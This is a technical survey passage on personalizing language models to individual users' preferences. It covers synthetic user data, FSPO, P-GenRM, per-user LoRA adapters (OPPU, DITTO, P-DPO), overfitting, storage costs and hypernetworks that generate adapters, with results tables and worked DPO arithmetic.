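The model can first write a persona from the comparisons and then answer. Singh and colleagues trained this step on pairs of personas that the model had written for the same user, treating the one closer in meaning to the user's true description as preferred. This requires a true description, which is available for synthetic users but not for most real ones. In one example, the user was a 53-year-old travel blogger who values mindfulness and compassionate choices. From her comparisons, the model inferred that she values human connection and nature over technology and wealth, and it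 suggested volunteering in community gardens. It identified some of her values but not her travel writing.

### Building synthetic users

Training across users requires many comparisons from many people, and real datasets have few per person. Singh and colleagues therefore generated 1.38 million examples with language models, in three domains:

- **Reviews** of films, books and shows, for users who like them positive or negative, and short or long.
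- **Explanations** for different levels of education, with an easy version for five levels and a harder one for 550 users with different expertise in different subjects.
- **Roleplay**, which covers general questions from 1,500 personas that differ in age, gender, region and many smaller details.

The researchers wanted the data to be diverse, so that real users would resemble something the model had seen. Sampling repeatedly from one model gave nearly identical answers, with an average similarity of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. They asked for several viewpoints on each question, generated an answer from each viewpoint and used several models. This lowered the average similarity to 0.71. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might be to watch videos, buy a recipe book or take a class.

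The data also had to be consistent, because a model can't infer a taste from random choices. Many personas lacked the detail needed to decide a comparison. If a persona doesn't mention diet, for example, the labelling model may prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. In such cases, Singh and colleagues chose a response at random and added a fact to the persona that would lead to the same choice next time. The entropy of the labels, a measure of their randomness, fell from 0.64 to 0.13. If all comparisons were equally uncertain, that would mean going from a 66–34 split to about 97–3. They also dropped comparisons whose label changed when they swapped the order of the two responses.

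Finally, they regenerated data when the synthetic users disagreed with one another too much. If the users had nothing in common, what the model learned from one wouldn't help it with another.

Singh and colleagues consider both the diversity and the consistency of the training data crucial for transfer to real people. The evidence is indirect. They measured how similar the answers were and how random the labels were, but they didn't test whether a model trained on less diverse or less consistent data did worse with real people.

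### What FSPO achieved

Averaged over the three domains, FSPO's answers won 87% of comparisons against Llama 3.2 3B without personalization. GPT-4o was the judge and read each synthetic user's true description. The Roleplay results, for new users and new questions, are the most informative:

| Model | Win rate against the unpersonalized model |
|---|---|
| Trained across users without a preference loss | 62.8% |
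| Untrained, with comparisons in the prompt | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Trained on pooled preferences, no user information | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with an inferred persona | 90.3% |
| Untrained, with the true persona in the prompt | 90.9% |

The model trained on pooled preferences had no information about the user and still had a win rate of 72.4%. It had learned what the synthetic users, and the kind of judge that labelled their preferences, generally favored. FSPO's 82.6% therefore includes a large gain unrelated to personalization, and the 10-point difference between the two models better measures what the history added. The persona step added almost 8 more points.

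FSPO's win rate rose with the number of comparisons in the user's history, from 65.7% with one to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. With four, it only matched the model trained on pooled preferences. The amount of training data also affected the win rate, which was 70.1% with a tenth of the preference data for each user.

Personalization is also easier in some domains than others. For the five education levels, an untrained model with comparisons in its prompt already had a win rate of 92.4%, and FSPO raised this only to 97.8%. A few choices make it obvious whether somebody wants an explanation for a child or for an expert. On reviews, where tastes are less extreme, the untrained model with eight comparisons had a win rate of 69.1%, and FSPO had 80.4%.

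Singh and colleagues tested FSPO with 50 real people, recruited online and evenly split by gender and continent. Each person made nine comparisons, which went into FSPO's prompt, and then chose between a personalized answer and a baseline answer on 11 new questions. The questions asked for recommendations, such as what to do at the weekend. Participants preferred FSPO's answers 68.2% of the time against the unpersonalized model and 72.3% against a model fine-tuned on answers from the same synthetic data. The paper's summary reports the average, about 70%. The researchers kept length, formatting and the number of viewpoints similar across answers, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

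This is good evidence that training on synthetic users can produce answers that real people like better. It is weaker evidence that the answers suited each person, because neither baseline had been trained on the synthetic users' preferences. The human study left out the model trained on pooled preferences, which had done very well with synthetic users. In *PRISM-X*, that kind of model came very close to the individually tuned one. The human study also had no control in which people saw answers written for another participant. Its statistical test treated every judgment as independent, although each person made 11. A win rate near 70% would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

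The setting was more controlled than an assistant's normal use. Nine choices between two responses give 512 possible histories, and the researchers prepared answers for all of them in advance. Ines's comparisons would concern her own questions, which no one could prepare for.

FSPO can also predict which response a user will prefer, because a policy trained this way assigns each response an implicit reward. On PRISM, Singh and colleagues report 82.8% accuracy, against 61.7% for a model trained on pooled preferences. Other personalized models have gained only a few points on PRISM, and the paper gives few details of the test. One possible explanation for the larger gain is that comparisons from the same prompt appeared in both the history and the test. PRISM users could rate several answers to the same prompt, so the model could then infer some of the test answers from the history.

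### Writing a rubric before scoring

A *generative reward model* writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trained one to read a user's history, write a persona for the current situation, and then write a weighted rubric. The model scores each response against that rubric. For Ines's question about the home office, the rubric might give 40% of the marks for brevity, 40% for a link to official guidance and 20% for completeness. For a question about appealing a penalty, completeness might get more. The model's parameters are the same for every user.

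The shared training has three stages:

1. The model imitates evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, after the researchers filtered out poor ones.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards it for giving the preferred response the higher score. It gets a smaller reward, set by a judge model, if its reasoning covers the preferences that the user stated. The model doesn't see those statements, so it learns to infer them from the history.
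3. It practises on increasingly difficult comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues used real people's choices, from the same filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data as SynthesizeMe. These are the accuracies with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with the history in its prompt | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Trained reward model without user information | 67.2% | 63.3% |
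| Trained reward model with SynthesizeMe's prompts | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with repeated scoring | 75.9% | 68.1% |

GPO and VPL did worse than a reward model that ignored the user, perhaps partly because that model was trained on the larger, unfiltered data. Still, VPL's 25-point lead over an ordinary reward model with simulated users became a deficit of 5 to 9 points with real ones. An ordinary reward model could do no better than chance in the simulation, but real people agree often enough to make it a strong baseline.

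P-GenRM beat the ordinary reward model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena, where the standard errors are about 2 points, and by 2 points on PRISM, where they are about 0.6. These gains needed training beyond the imitation stage, after which the model scored 66.8% on Chatbot Arena and 57.1% on PRISM, below the ordinary reward model. But o3, a much stronger model, scored 69.1% and 63.9% with only instructions to write a persona and a rubric first. A developer with access to a strong model may therefore get much of the benefit without training.

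The last row of the table comes from scoring each response many times. The model writes 16 rubrics for the user and also scores the response from the point of view of eight similar users, found by sorting all users into 50 clusters. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the similar users, who could help most when a new user has little history. But writing 32 rubrics for the user alone did almost as well, at 75.6% and 67.7%, and using only the similar users lowered accuracy to 66.9% and 57.7%. Most of the gain seems to come from averaging out the model's randomness, which might help an unpersonalized judge too.

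Preference Learning Using Summarization trains a summarizer and a reward model together. Like P-GenRM, it turns the history into text before predicting, but P-GenRM adapts its text to the question, so it has to write a new persona and rubric for each one.

### Do the models use the labels?

Reading past comparisons can improve a model even if it hasn't learned what they mean. The histories that go with a right answer may share a topic or a phrase, and the model can rely on that instead of on the user's choices. Wang and colleagues tested for this in the label-reversal experiment, using reward models trained to read four past comparisons.

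Swapping the labels changed only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions. All of them should have changed, because the researchers kept a reversal only if it clearly implied the opposite choice on the new comparison. They could check this because their users were simulated and followed known rules.

The history raised the models' training accuracy from about half to 97% or more on the dataset with the two simulated users who preferred helpfulness or honesty. On new prompts, however, the smaller model's accuracy with the history was only 53%. Such a large difference suggests memorization. If a training comparison always came with the same four past comparisons, the model could learn that a history mentioning one question goes with response A and a history mentioning another goes with response B. This shortcut would work perfectly in training without using the labels, but it wouldn't help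 with new prompts.

The low figure also reflects how little these models had learned. Across three datasets and two models, adding the history raised test accuracy by only 1.6 to 6 points over a reward model without it. Many of the initially correct predictions were probably lucky guesses or matched what most users liked, and neither would change with the labels. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can fail to teach a model to use labels, but it leaves open whether a model that predicts individuals well would also ignore them.

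Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues added an instruction explaining what the labels meant, in both training and testing. On the dataset with two kinds of user, the share of changed predictions rose from 6.8% to 9.0%. With four kinds, it fell from 20.8% to 8.2%, and accuracy fell too. Their own method, which writes the comparisons into a few of the model's weights, changed 77.81% of predictions.

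VPL's results look inconsistent with this. In the original tests, it depended on the labels and reached 75% on the dataset with two kinds of user, but it scored 50% when Wang and colleagues ran it on their version. The training data may explain the difference. Poddar and colleagues showed the model each training comparison four or eight times with different histories, and found this essential with larger datasets. FSPO also draws a new history whenever training returns to a user. Varying the history makes memorization much harder, so a developer who trains such a model should vary it too.

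The main limit of the label-reversal experiment is that its models were small. They had 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants, and larger models are generally better at following what their prompts contain. The evidence on other models is mixed. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, built a synthetic test in which any of the candidate responses could be the right one, depending on the history in the prompt. Off-the-shelf language models struggled to work out the preferences from that feedback, but they had no special training in reading histories.

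FSPO's results on reviews suggest that such training can work at 3 billion parameters. Some users wanted positive reviews and others wanted negative ones, so a model that ignored the labels would have had trouble pleasing both, yet FSPO won 80% of comparisons. Reversing the labels in FSPO's prompts would test this more directly, but Singh and colleagues don't report doing so.

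## Training separate weights for each user

The models in the previous section learn from many users in advance and then only read or encode Ines's comparisons. With per-user weights, a developer instead trains on her own data and can use her whole history. But that history is very little data for training a model, so the main difficulty is learning her taste without memorizing her examples.

### From one user's history to an adapter

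For Ines, the procedure has six steps:

1. Adapt a shared base to the task. The developer first trains one model on other users' data, so that it already answers tax questions competently. Otherwise Ines's data has to teach the task as well as her taste. (The per-group fine-tuning in the GPO experiments skipped this step.)
2. Build training examples from her history. An example can be a request with the text she wrote in reply, or one of her comparisons. If the prompts will also contain retrieved items, each example may use only items older than itself.
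3. Attach a LoRA adapter. A common choice is rank 8 on two attention matrices in each layer.
4. Choose the loss, which is either imitation of her texts or a preference loss such as DPO.
5. Stop early, often after two or three passes over the data.
6. Test on later data. The system will have to predict future choices, so the developer trains on her oldest examples and tests on her newest. A random split could also put two nearly identical questions from the same afternoon on both sides.

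Splitting Ines's 200 comparisons by date might give 140 for training, 30 for deciding when to stop and 30 for the test. Thirty comparisons can't reliably show whether the second or the third pass was better. Choosing the number of passes on a separate group of users and applying it to everyone is safer. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) chose their own method's settings this way.

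### Imitation and comparisons

Imitation training minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_{\theta_u}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the next token of a text Ines wrote and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. It makes her wording more probable, which suits an assistant that drafts emails in her name. It is weaker evidence of what she likes to read. Ines might write long letters to clients and still want two-line answers from an assistant. Imitation also gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

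DPO on her comparisons addresses both problems. Take the VAT question, for which she preferred two lines to six paragraphs. Suppose that training so far has raised the log-probability of the short answer by 2, relative to the reference model, and lowered that of the long one by 1. The short answer is now 7.4 times as probable as before, and the long one 0.37 times. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin and the loss are

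$$0.1 \times \big(2 - (-1)\big) = 0.3, \qquad -\log \sigma(0.3) = -\log 0.574 \approx 0.55$$

Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The implied probability that Ines picks the short answer has risen from 50% to 57%. The next update pushes the two log-probabilities further apart with a strength of $0.1 \times (1 - 0.574) \approx 0.043$. This push weakens as the difference between the log-ratios grows, but it never reaches zero. The difference would have to grow from 3 to about 22.5 to bring the loss down to 0.1.

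The loss depends only on that difference. Log-ratios of −3 and −6 also give 0.55, even though the answer Ines preferred has become 20 times less probable. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee better answers. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) calls it "personalization divergence" when the training objective improves but the personalized text gets worse. The paper warns that noisy or automatically generated pairs increase the risk, because superficial stylistic features can dominate the loss. It still found DPO more stable and effective for personalization than the alternatives it tried.

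Many users leave texts but no rejected alternatives to pair with them for DPO. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) samples several responses from the model and uses the one that the user's adapter rates as least likely to come from that user as the rejected response. The user's real text serves as the preferred response.

### One adapter per user: OPPU

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced One PEFT Per User (OPPU) in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, where PEFT means parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Each user gets a LoRA adapter, trained by imitation on that user's history. The researchers tested OPPU on seven tasks from LaMP, a personalization benchmark, using the 100 users with the longest histories. They trained the shared base model, Llama 2 7B, on data from everyone else. They then trained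 each rank-8 adapter for two or three passes over the data.

They compared the adapters with two kinds of prompt. The first contained one, two or four past items, retrieved by word overlap. The second contained a profile that a language model had written from the history, with or without one retrieved item. The table gives the best result of each kind. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated text shares with the one the user wrote.

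| Task and measure | Average history | No user information | Best prompt | Adapter alone | Adapter with best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper a researcher cites, accuracy | 318 items | 65.9% | 75.6% | 68.3% | 79.7% |
| News category, accuracy | 220 | 78.7% | 83.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Film tag, accuracy | 56 | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.8% |
| Product rating, average error in stars | 960 | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.143 |
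| News headline, ROUGE-1 | 270 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Paper title, ROUGE-1 | 443 | 0.476 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweet, ROUGE-1 | 121 | 0.527 | 0.577 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

Tan and colleagues report that OPPU's adapter, combined with a prompt, beat every baseline on all seven tasks. On its own, the adapter beat the best prompt only on product ratings and, barely, on paper titles. Adding the adapter to a prompt always improved results, though by only 0.001 on headlines.

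Four of the tests are also small. The rating task has 112 questions, and the errors total about 25 stars with no user information, 24 with the best prompt, 20 with the adapter and 16 with both. On the citation task, the model answered 98 of 123 questions correctly with both and 93 with the best prompt.

The prompts contained at most four past items, and the adapter's advantage shrank as the number of items grew. Models with larger context windows can fit far more than four, so these results probably overstate what an adapter would add today.

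Adapters have a clearer advantage on some tasks when nothing in the user's history resembles the request. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 100 past items least similar to each question. When the task was writing paper titles, retrieval scored 0.475, no better than using no user information, while an adapter trained on those items scored 0.493. An adapter could therefore help with Ines's letter of condolence, where a search by subject fails. On tweets, however, retrieval still beat the adapter, 0.543 to 0.528.

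The form of the user's history also matters. Adapters for tagging films reached 60.0% when trained on descriptions paired with the user's tags, but only 48.6% with descriptions alone and 49.9% with tags alone, barely above the unpersonalized model's 47.8%. Training on Ines's letters alone may likewise teach a model little about answering her questions.

Sui and colleagues reran OPPU in 2026 on six of the tasks, with three training runs each. Adapters scored higher than a prompt with one retrieved item on five of them, including film tags (61.9% compared with 55.2%), and lower on news categories (80.1% compared with 81.7%). Adapters also did better on longer texts, such as product reviews, where ROUGE-1 was 0.346 for adapters and 0.322 for retrieval.

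But some of these gains may not come from personalization. On headlines, the shared base scored 0.186, adapters trained on a single past headline scored 0.215, and adapters trained on full histories (270 headlines on average) scored 0.216. One headline reveals much less about a journalist's style than 270 do, so the extra training may have improved headlines in general, or the set-ups may have differed in some other way. Training each adapter on another journalist's headlines would help settle this.

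### DITTO: a handful of demonstrations

Few people have 270 suitable texts on file. DITTO, which Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, introduced, needs fewer than ten *demonstrations*, meaning texts that the user wrote or corrected. It assumes that the user would prefer a demonstration to anything the model writes, so the model's own drafts can serve as rejected responses:

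1. A short round of imitation training on the demonstrations produces a first adapter.
2. The model writes several drafts for each demonstration's prompt.
3. DPO trains the adapter on pairs of texts. In 70% of them, a demonstration beats a current draft. In 20%, it beats a draft from an earlier round, and in the remaining 10% a newer draft beats an older one.
4. The model writes new drafts and the training repeats.

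With seven demonstrations and ten drafts for each, one round produces 70 comparisons without asking the user anything.

Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 writers, training on seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which output sounded more like the writer. The researchers then recruited 16 people, who each wrote four emails for two tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback. These participants judged emails for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often each method won against the others.

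| Method | Emails and blogs, GPT-4 as judge | News, GPT-4 as judge | Emails, participants as judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | – | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral 7B with the demonstrations in its prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | – |
| Mistral 7B with imitation training | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
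| Mistral 7B with DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

A small model trained with DITTO on four emails did better than GPT-4, a much larger model, with the same emails in its prompt. Many participants were doctoral students used to writing prompts, yet the prompts they wrote worked slightly worse than giving GPT-4 their example emails. DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with examples was significant in the user study and on news, but not on emails and blogs.

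Part of DITTO's lead may have little to do with training on the individual's own writing. The phrases that most distinguished GPT-4's emails from DITTO's included clichés such as "hope this message finds you well". A model trained on someone else's emails might also have dropped those clichés, but Shaikh and colleagues didn't test such a model.

They also tested demonstrations against comparisons, though for only one person, who wrote four emails and labelled 500 pairs of drafts. DPO on pairs written by the untrained model didn't bring the model closer to that person's emails. 500 pairs weren't enough to match DITTO even when the drafts came from a model already trained on the demonstrations. If both drafts are far from what someone wants, choosing between them reveals little. Ines's comparisons are more useful because many include an answer she really likes. A developer with no feedback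 from her yet should probably ask her to correct a few answers before asking her to rank dozens.

Later studies of imitation used much more text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared passages by trained writers with AI passages in the style of the same author. When the AI had only instructions and a few examples, readers with creative-writing degrees strongly favoured the human passages on style, with an odds ratio of 0.16 (1 means no preference, and higher values favour the AI). After the AI was fine-tuned on the author's complete works, the odds ratio rose to 8.16. For writing quality it rose less, from 0.13 to 1.87. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) similarly found that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of comparisons on quality when the AI had only a prompt, and that fine-tuning nearly closed the gap between experts and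 lay readers. These readers judged whether a text matched a famous author, not whether an assistant's answers suited its user.

### Personalized Soups: mixing trained preferences

Instead of training an adapter for every user, a developer can train one for each common preference and mix them. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained six policies with reinforcement learning, in three opposed pairs: simple or expert, concise or detailed, friendly or unfriendly. A user's policy is a weighted average of their parameters:

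$$\theta_u = \sum_i w_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Ines might get equal parts of the "expert" and "concise" policies. This requires no training specific to her, but someone has to know what she prefers, and the mix can only include preferences that already have a trained policy.

The main comparison was with a single policy trained on all eight combinations of preferences, with the user's combination stated in the prompt. GPT-4 as judge preferred the mixed policies in 53.0% of decided cases, but human judges preferred them in only 43.8%, so people favored the shared model over separately trained weights. Human judges did prefer the mixed policies to an untrained model with the preferences in its prompt, in 62.5% of cases. The results for both trained methods may be slightly inflated, because Jang and colleagues used the 50 prompts of the final evaluation to choose which version of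 each policy to keep.

Mixing policies has the advantage when the number of preferences grows. To add sassy and sarcastic styles, the researchers had to train only two more policies, whereas they had to retrain the single policy on all 16 combinations of preferences. The mixture won 59.1% of the comparisons that had a winner, but GPT-4 was the only judge, and it had favoured mixing in an earlier comparison where people did not.

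Later work merges adapters trained for individual users instead of adapters for predefined preferences. *MTA* (2025) builds a bank of adapters from selected users, merges those that suit a new user, and then trains a small additional adapter on that person's few examples. In the 2026 rerun by Sui and colleagues, MTA did about as well as OPPU on headlines and paper titles but much worse on film tags, where it scored 52.6% and OPPU scored 61.9%.

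### P-DPO: a shared policy with a few personal vectors

P-DPO trains one language model on everyone's comparisons together with a small set of vectors for each user. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, place these vectors in front of the prompt, as *PRISM-X* later did. Ines's vectors are

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

where $e_0$ is common to all users and $o_u$ is her personal offset. The loss for each comparison is

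$$\alpha\, L_{\text{DPO}}(e_u) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{DPO}}(e_0)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, training gives equal weight to fitting her choice with her own vectors and fitting it with the common ones. The common vectors therefore come to reflect what most people like, and a new user starts with them. In another version, each user's vectors are a mixture of 10 or 100 shared sets, so one user's data can also improve the vectors of users with similar tastes.

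In a simulation with ten users, seven always preferred the longer of two summaries and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model produced empty summaries for those three. Li and colleagues treat this as correct, since an empty summary is the shortest possible, but it would be a serious failure for an assistant. If Ines always picks the shorter answer, nothing in DPO keeps the model's answers from shrinking below two lines.

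On six simulated users built from the preferences in Personalized Soups, P-DPO won 90.9% of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on pooled data. It also won 70.2% against an untrained model with the user's true preference in its prompt. GPT-4 judged both sets of comparisons.

On PRISM, whose comparisons come from real people, P-DPO beat pooled DPO 62% to 66% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge. That test had only 76 examples and counted ties as wins for both sides. Half of its 20 users were new, so the model had only the common vectors for them, and their results can't show a benefit from personal vectors. In a larger test with 70 users, the win rate was 65.4%. But the returning participants in *PRISM-X* barely preferred individual tuning to pooled tuning, so using GPT-4o as the judge may overstate the benefit.

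### Overfitting on few examples

Each of Ines's 200 choices provides at most one bit of information, for a total of at most 200 bits. OPPU's adapter has 4.19 million trainable parameters, more than enough to memorize every choice without learning the reasons for them.

The usual sign of overfitting is that accuracy keeps rising on the training comparisons while it stalls or falls on later ones. Phrases and facts from the training examples may also turn up in generated text where they don't belong. Skills that don't come up in the user's history can decline too. After DITTO training, models often refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues avoided this by switching the adapter off for general requests. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), which trains a small model on one person's texts, also accepts some loss of instruction-following.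 It notes that continued training on a narrow collection is known to cause this unless the developer mixes in general data.

Averages can hide poor results for individual users. Among ten authors of emails and blogs, with seven texts each, imitation training won 86% of comparisons for one author and 18% for another. DITTO's results for the same authors varied less, from 58% to 82%, but began to get worse after more than six rounds.

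Very light training avoids memorization but may improve the model little. Augenstein and colleagues trained each user's adapter for two steps on eight examples. With one small model, the average score was 33.06 with a shared adapter and 33.27 with per-user adapters, and 40% of users saw no improvement.

Personalization can reduce accuracy when a user's history is short. On news categorization, Sui and colleagues' shared base model was 78.3% accurate. PerFit, which trains small shifts in the model's internal activations for each user, scored 67.9% with one past article, 72.4% with 32 and 81.8% with full histories. OPPU stayed at 79.3% from one article to 32, so it did no harm but barely benefited from the additional articles. Retrieving a single article also lowered accuracy, to 75.0%, so the problem isn't confined to training.

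### A shared start, a penalty and other users' data

Meta-learning can find starting weights from which a few examples go a long way. *One Adapts to Any* applies this to reward models. Each user's reward is a weighted mixture of shared reward functions, and only the mixing weights are personal. In an inner loop, training takes one or a few steps from common starting weights $w_0$ on one user's comparisons:

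$$w_u = w_0 - \eta\, \nabla L_u(w_0)$$

An outer loop then adjusts $w_0$ and the shared functions so that the adapted weights $w_u$ work well across users. Training on Ines's comparisons then only has to set a few mixing weights.

A penalty keeps the personal weights near that start. Training minimizes

$$L_u(\theta_u) + \lambda \lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

so a change has to improve the predictions enough to pay for itself. In DPO, $\beta$ and the fixed reference model play a similar role. DITTO shows how much this can matter. Its win rate on emails and blogs fell from 70.1% to 45.8% when Shaikh and colleagues moved the reference model along with the policy in each round. Neither safeguard would reliably prevent the empty summaries in Li and colleagues' simulation, so a developer should also include comparisons in which the shorter answer is too short.

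The third remedy is to borrow from other users, since adapters trained independently for different people have much in common. Sui and colleagues used some users' data to find 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, that accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with 0.8% for random directions. How far an adapter moves along those directions can still differ from user to user.

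LINEUP trains a shared bank of small adapters and fits only eight numbers to each user. It scored 64.5% on film tagging, against 61.9% for private adapters. Without the eight numbers it still scored 63.4%, because it uses the user's history and the current question to choose from the bank, so most of the improvement came from the parts trained on other people's data. Borrowing from other users doesn't always help when a user has little history, though. With one past headline per user, MTA, which borrows, scored 0.197, while OPPU, which trains a private adapter for each user, scored 0.215.

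Borrowing from other users normally requires users to pool their data. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) avoids this by using federated learning to train personal adapters with DPO.

### Storage

OPPU's adapter changes two matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. At rank 8, each correction has 65,536 numbers, so one user needs

$$32 \times 2 \times 65{,}536 \approx 4.19 \text{ million}$$

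At two bytes each, that is about 8.4 MB per user, or 8.4 TB for a million users. Storing more of the model, or less, changes the total enormously:

| What the developer stores for each user | Per user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy of a model with 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 14,000 TB |
| MTA's adapter | 20 MB | 20 TB |
| OPPU's adapter | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| Ten P-DPO vectors of 4,096 numbers | 82 KB | 82 GB |
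| LINEUP's eight numbers | 16 bytes | 16 MB |

These figures exclude the parts that all users share, which take about 151 MB for LINEUP. Ines's history of comparisons takes about 0.56 MB, at roughly four bytes of text per token, so an OPPU adapter would be 15 times as large as the history it was trained on.

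## Giving a user weights without a separate training run

An adapter trained on Ines's data keeps her history out of the prompt, but the developer has to train a new one for every user. Putting her history in the prompt requires no training, but the model has to process it before every answer. Some methods avoid both problems by processing the history once, as a model would process a prompt, and storing the result as parameters.

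### Networks that write an adapter

*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* used a hypernetwork to compute multipliers for a model's weights. The hypernetwork of Augenstein and colleagues writes a complete LoRA adapter. They designed it for phones, which can run a small language model but usually lack the memory to train one. The work falls into three phases:

1. **Shared training.** The developer trains the hypernetwork on many users' data, once, on a server.
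2. **Writing the adapter.** Ines's phone runs the hypernetwork on up to eight of her past texts and stores the adapter that comes out.
3. **Answering.** The phone attaches the adapter whenever she writes, and the prompt contains only her request.

The hypernetwork uses the language model already on the phone, with a small extra adapter attached, as an *embedder*. The model processes Ines's examples as one long text, and the hypernetwork averages the output vectors into a single vector that describes her. A separate two-layer network then produces each matrix of her adapter. Its first layer reduces her vector to 16 numbers, and its second layer uses those numbers to mix 16 learned matrices. For Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion parameters, the hypernetwork adds 14.1 million parameters and produces a rank-4 adapter with 630,272. The phone can delete the added parameters once the adapter exists.

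Shared training starts by teaching the embedder to give different users clearly different vectors. The main loop then repeats four steps:

1. Pick some users and draw two separate sets of examples from each.
2. Let the hypernetwork read the first set and write an adapter.
3. Attach the adapter to the language model and have it predict the user's texts in the second set.
4. Pass the error back through the language model and the hypernetwork, and change only the hypernetwork's own parameters.

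Group Preference Optimization splits each group's data in the same way, but it predicts scores, whereas the hypernetwork generates weights. Augenstein and colleagues also used a teacher, a model trained to read the same examples in its prompt. The hypernetwork learned to generate adapters that reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each next word, so that the adapter would have the same effect as the examples in the prompt.

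They tested the method on product reviews, Reddit posts and titles of scholarly papers, with users who were not in the training data. These are the results for reviews with Gemma 3 1B and rank-4 adapters. ROUGE-1 is on a scale of 0 to 100. Lower cross-entropy is better because it means the model assigns a higher probability to the user's real text.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | Users with a higher ROUGE-1 than with the shared adapter | Cross-entropy |
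|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter, no user information | 33.06 | – | 2.883 |
| Shared adapter trained to read examples in the prompt | 32.57 | 37% | 2.841 |
| Adapter trained on each user's examples | 33.27 | 60% | 2.878 |
| Generated adapter, with teacher | 34.08 | 77% | 2.885 |
| Generated adapter, without teacher | 34.03 | 78% | 2.853 |
| Generated adapter from another user's examples | 31.93 | 26% | 2.974 |

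Generated adapters had the highest ROUGE-1 in 11 of the 12 combinations of task, model and rank. Their gains over the shared adapter were 0.7 to 1.4 points on reviews and Reddit posts, and at most 0.5 on paper titles. The per-user training in this comparison was the very light kind described earlier, so it had little chance to do better.

However, the prompt had the best cross-entropy in every test on reviews and posts, and in the table the adapter learned from the teacher scored no better than the shared one. ROUGE counts shared words in text that the model wrote, while cross-entropy scores text that the user wrote, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Nobody asked the users which text they preferred. A developer would choose a different method depending on which measure they used, which is a good reason to test with people.

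Giving the hypernetwork another user's examples made its results worse than the shared adapter's, so it does use the examples. But another reviewer's examples also concern other products, so the test doesn't separate the effects of style and subject.

Augenstein and colleagues rank the methods by delay (the prompt is slowest) but don't time them. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure a similar method, Profile-to-PEFT, in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*. The language model first summarizes the user's history. A frozen embedding model then turns this summary and two retrieved items into a vector, and a network generates the adapter from that vector. The table shows averages over the LaMP tasks and three longer writing tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B.

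| Method | Classification accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | 52.2% | 0.295 | 31 ms |
| Two retrieved items in the prompt | 50.7% | 0.301 | 45 ms |
| User summary in the prompt | 56.5% | 0.312 | 67 ms |
| Full history in the prompt | 57.5% | 0.310 | 462 ms |
| OPPU, one trained adapter per user | 56.8% | 0.301 | 36 ms |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 58.0% | 0.322 | 40 ms |

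Profile-to-PEFT answered more than ten times as fast as the model with the full history, at about the same accuracy. It generated an adapter in 0.57 seconds, while training one took about 19 to 23 seconds. Training the hypernetwork took 27,167 seconds, or about seven and a half hours, so the method saves time overall only after about 1,450 users.

The 40 milliseconds probably don't include the 0.57 seconds. This matters because each new question needs a new adapter, since two of the inputs are items retrieved for that question. A developer can avoid this by generating the adapter from the summary alone, but in a test with unusual users, that lowered classification accuracy from 58.1% to 56.2%.

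Profile-to-PEFT improved when its training users were more varied, but hardly improved when there were just more of them. When the number of user clusters in the training data rose from 10 to 50, its F1 (a classification score that balances missed and false labels) for unusual users rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. Developers would therefore gain more from finding different kinds of user than from collecting more of the same kind.

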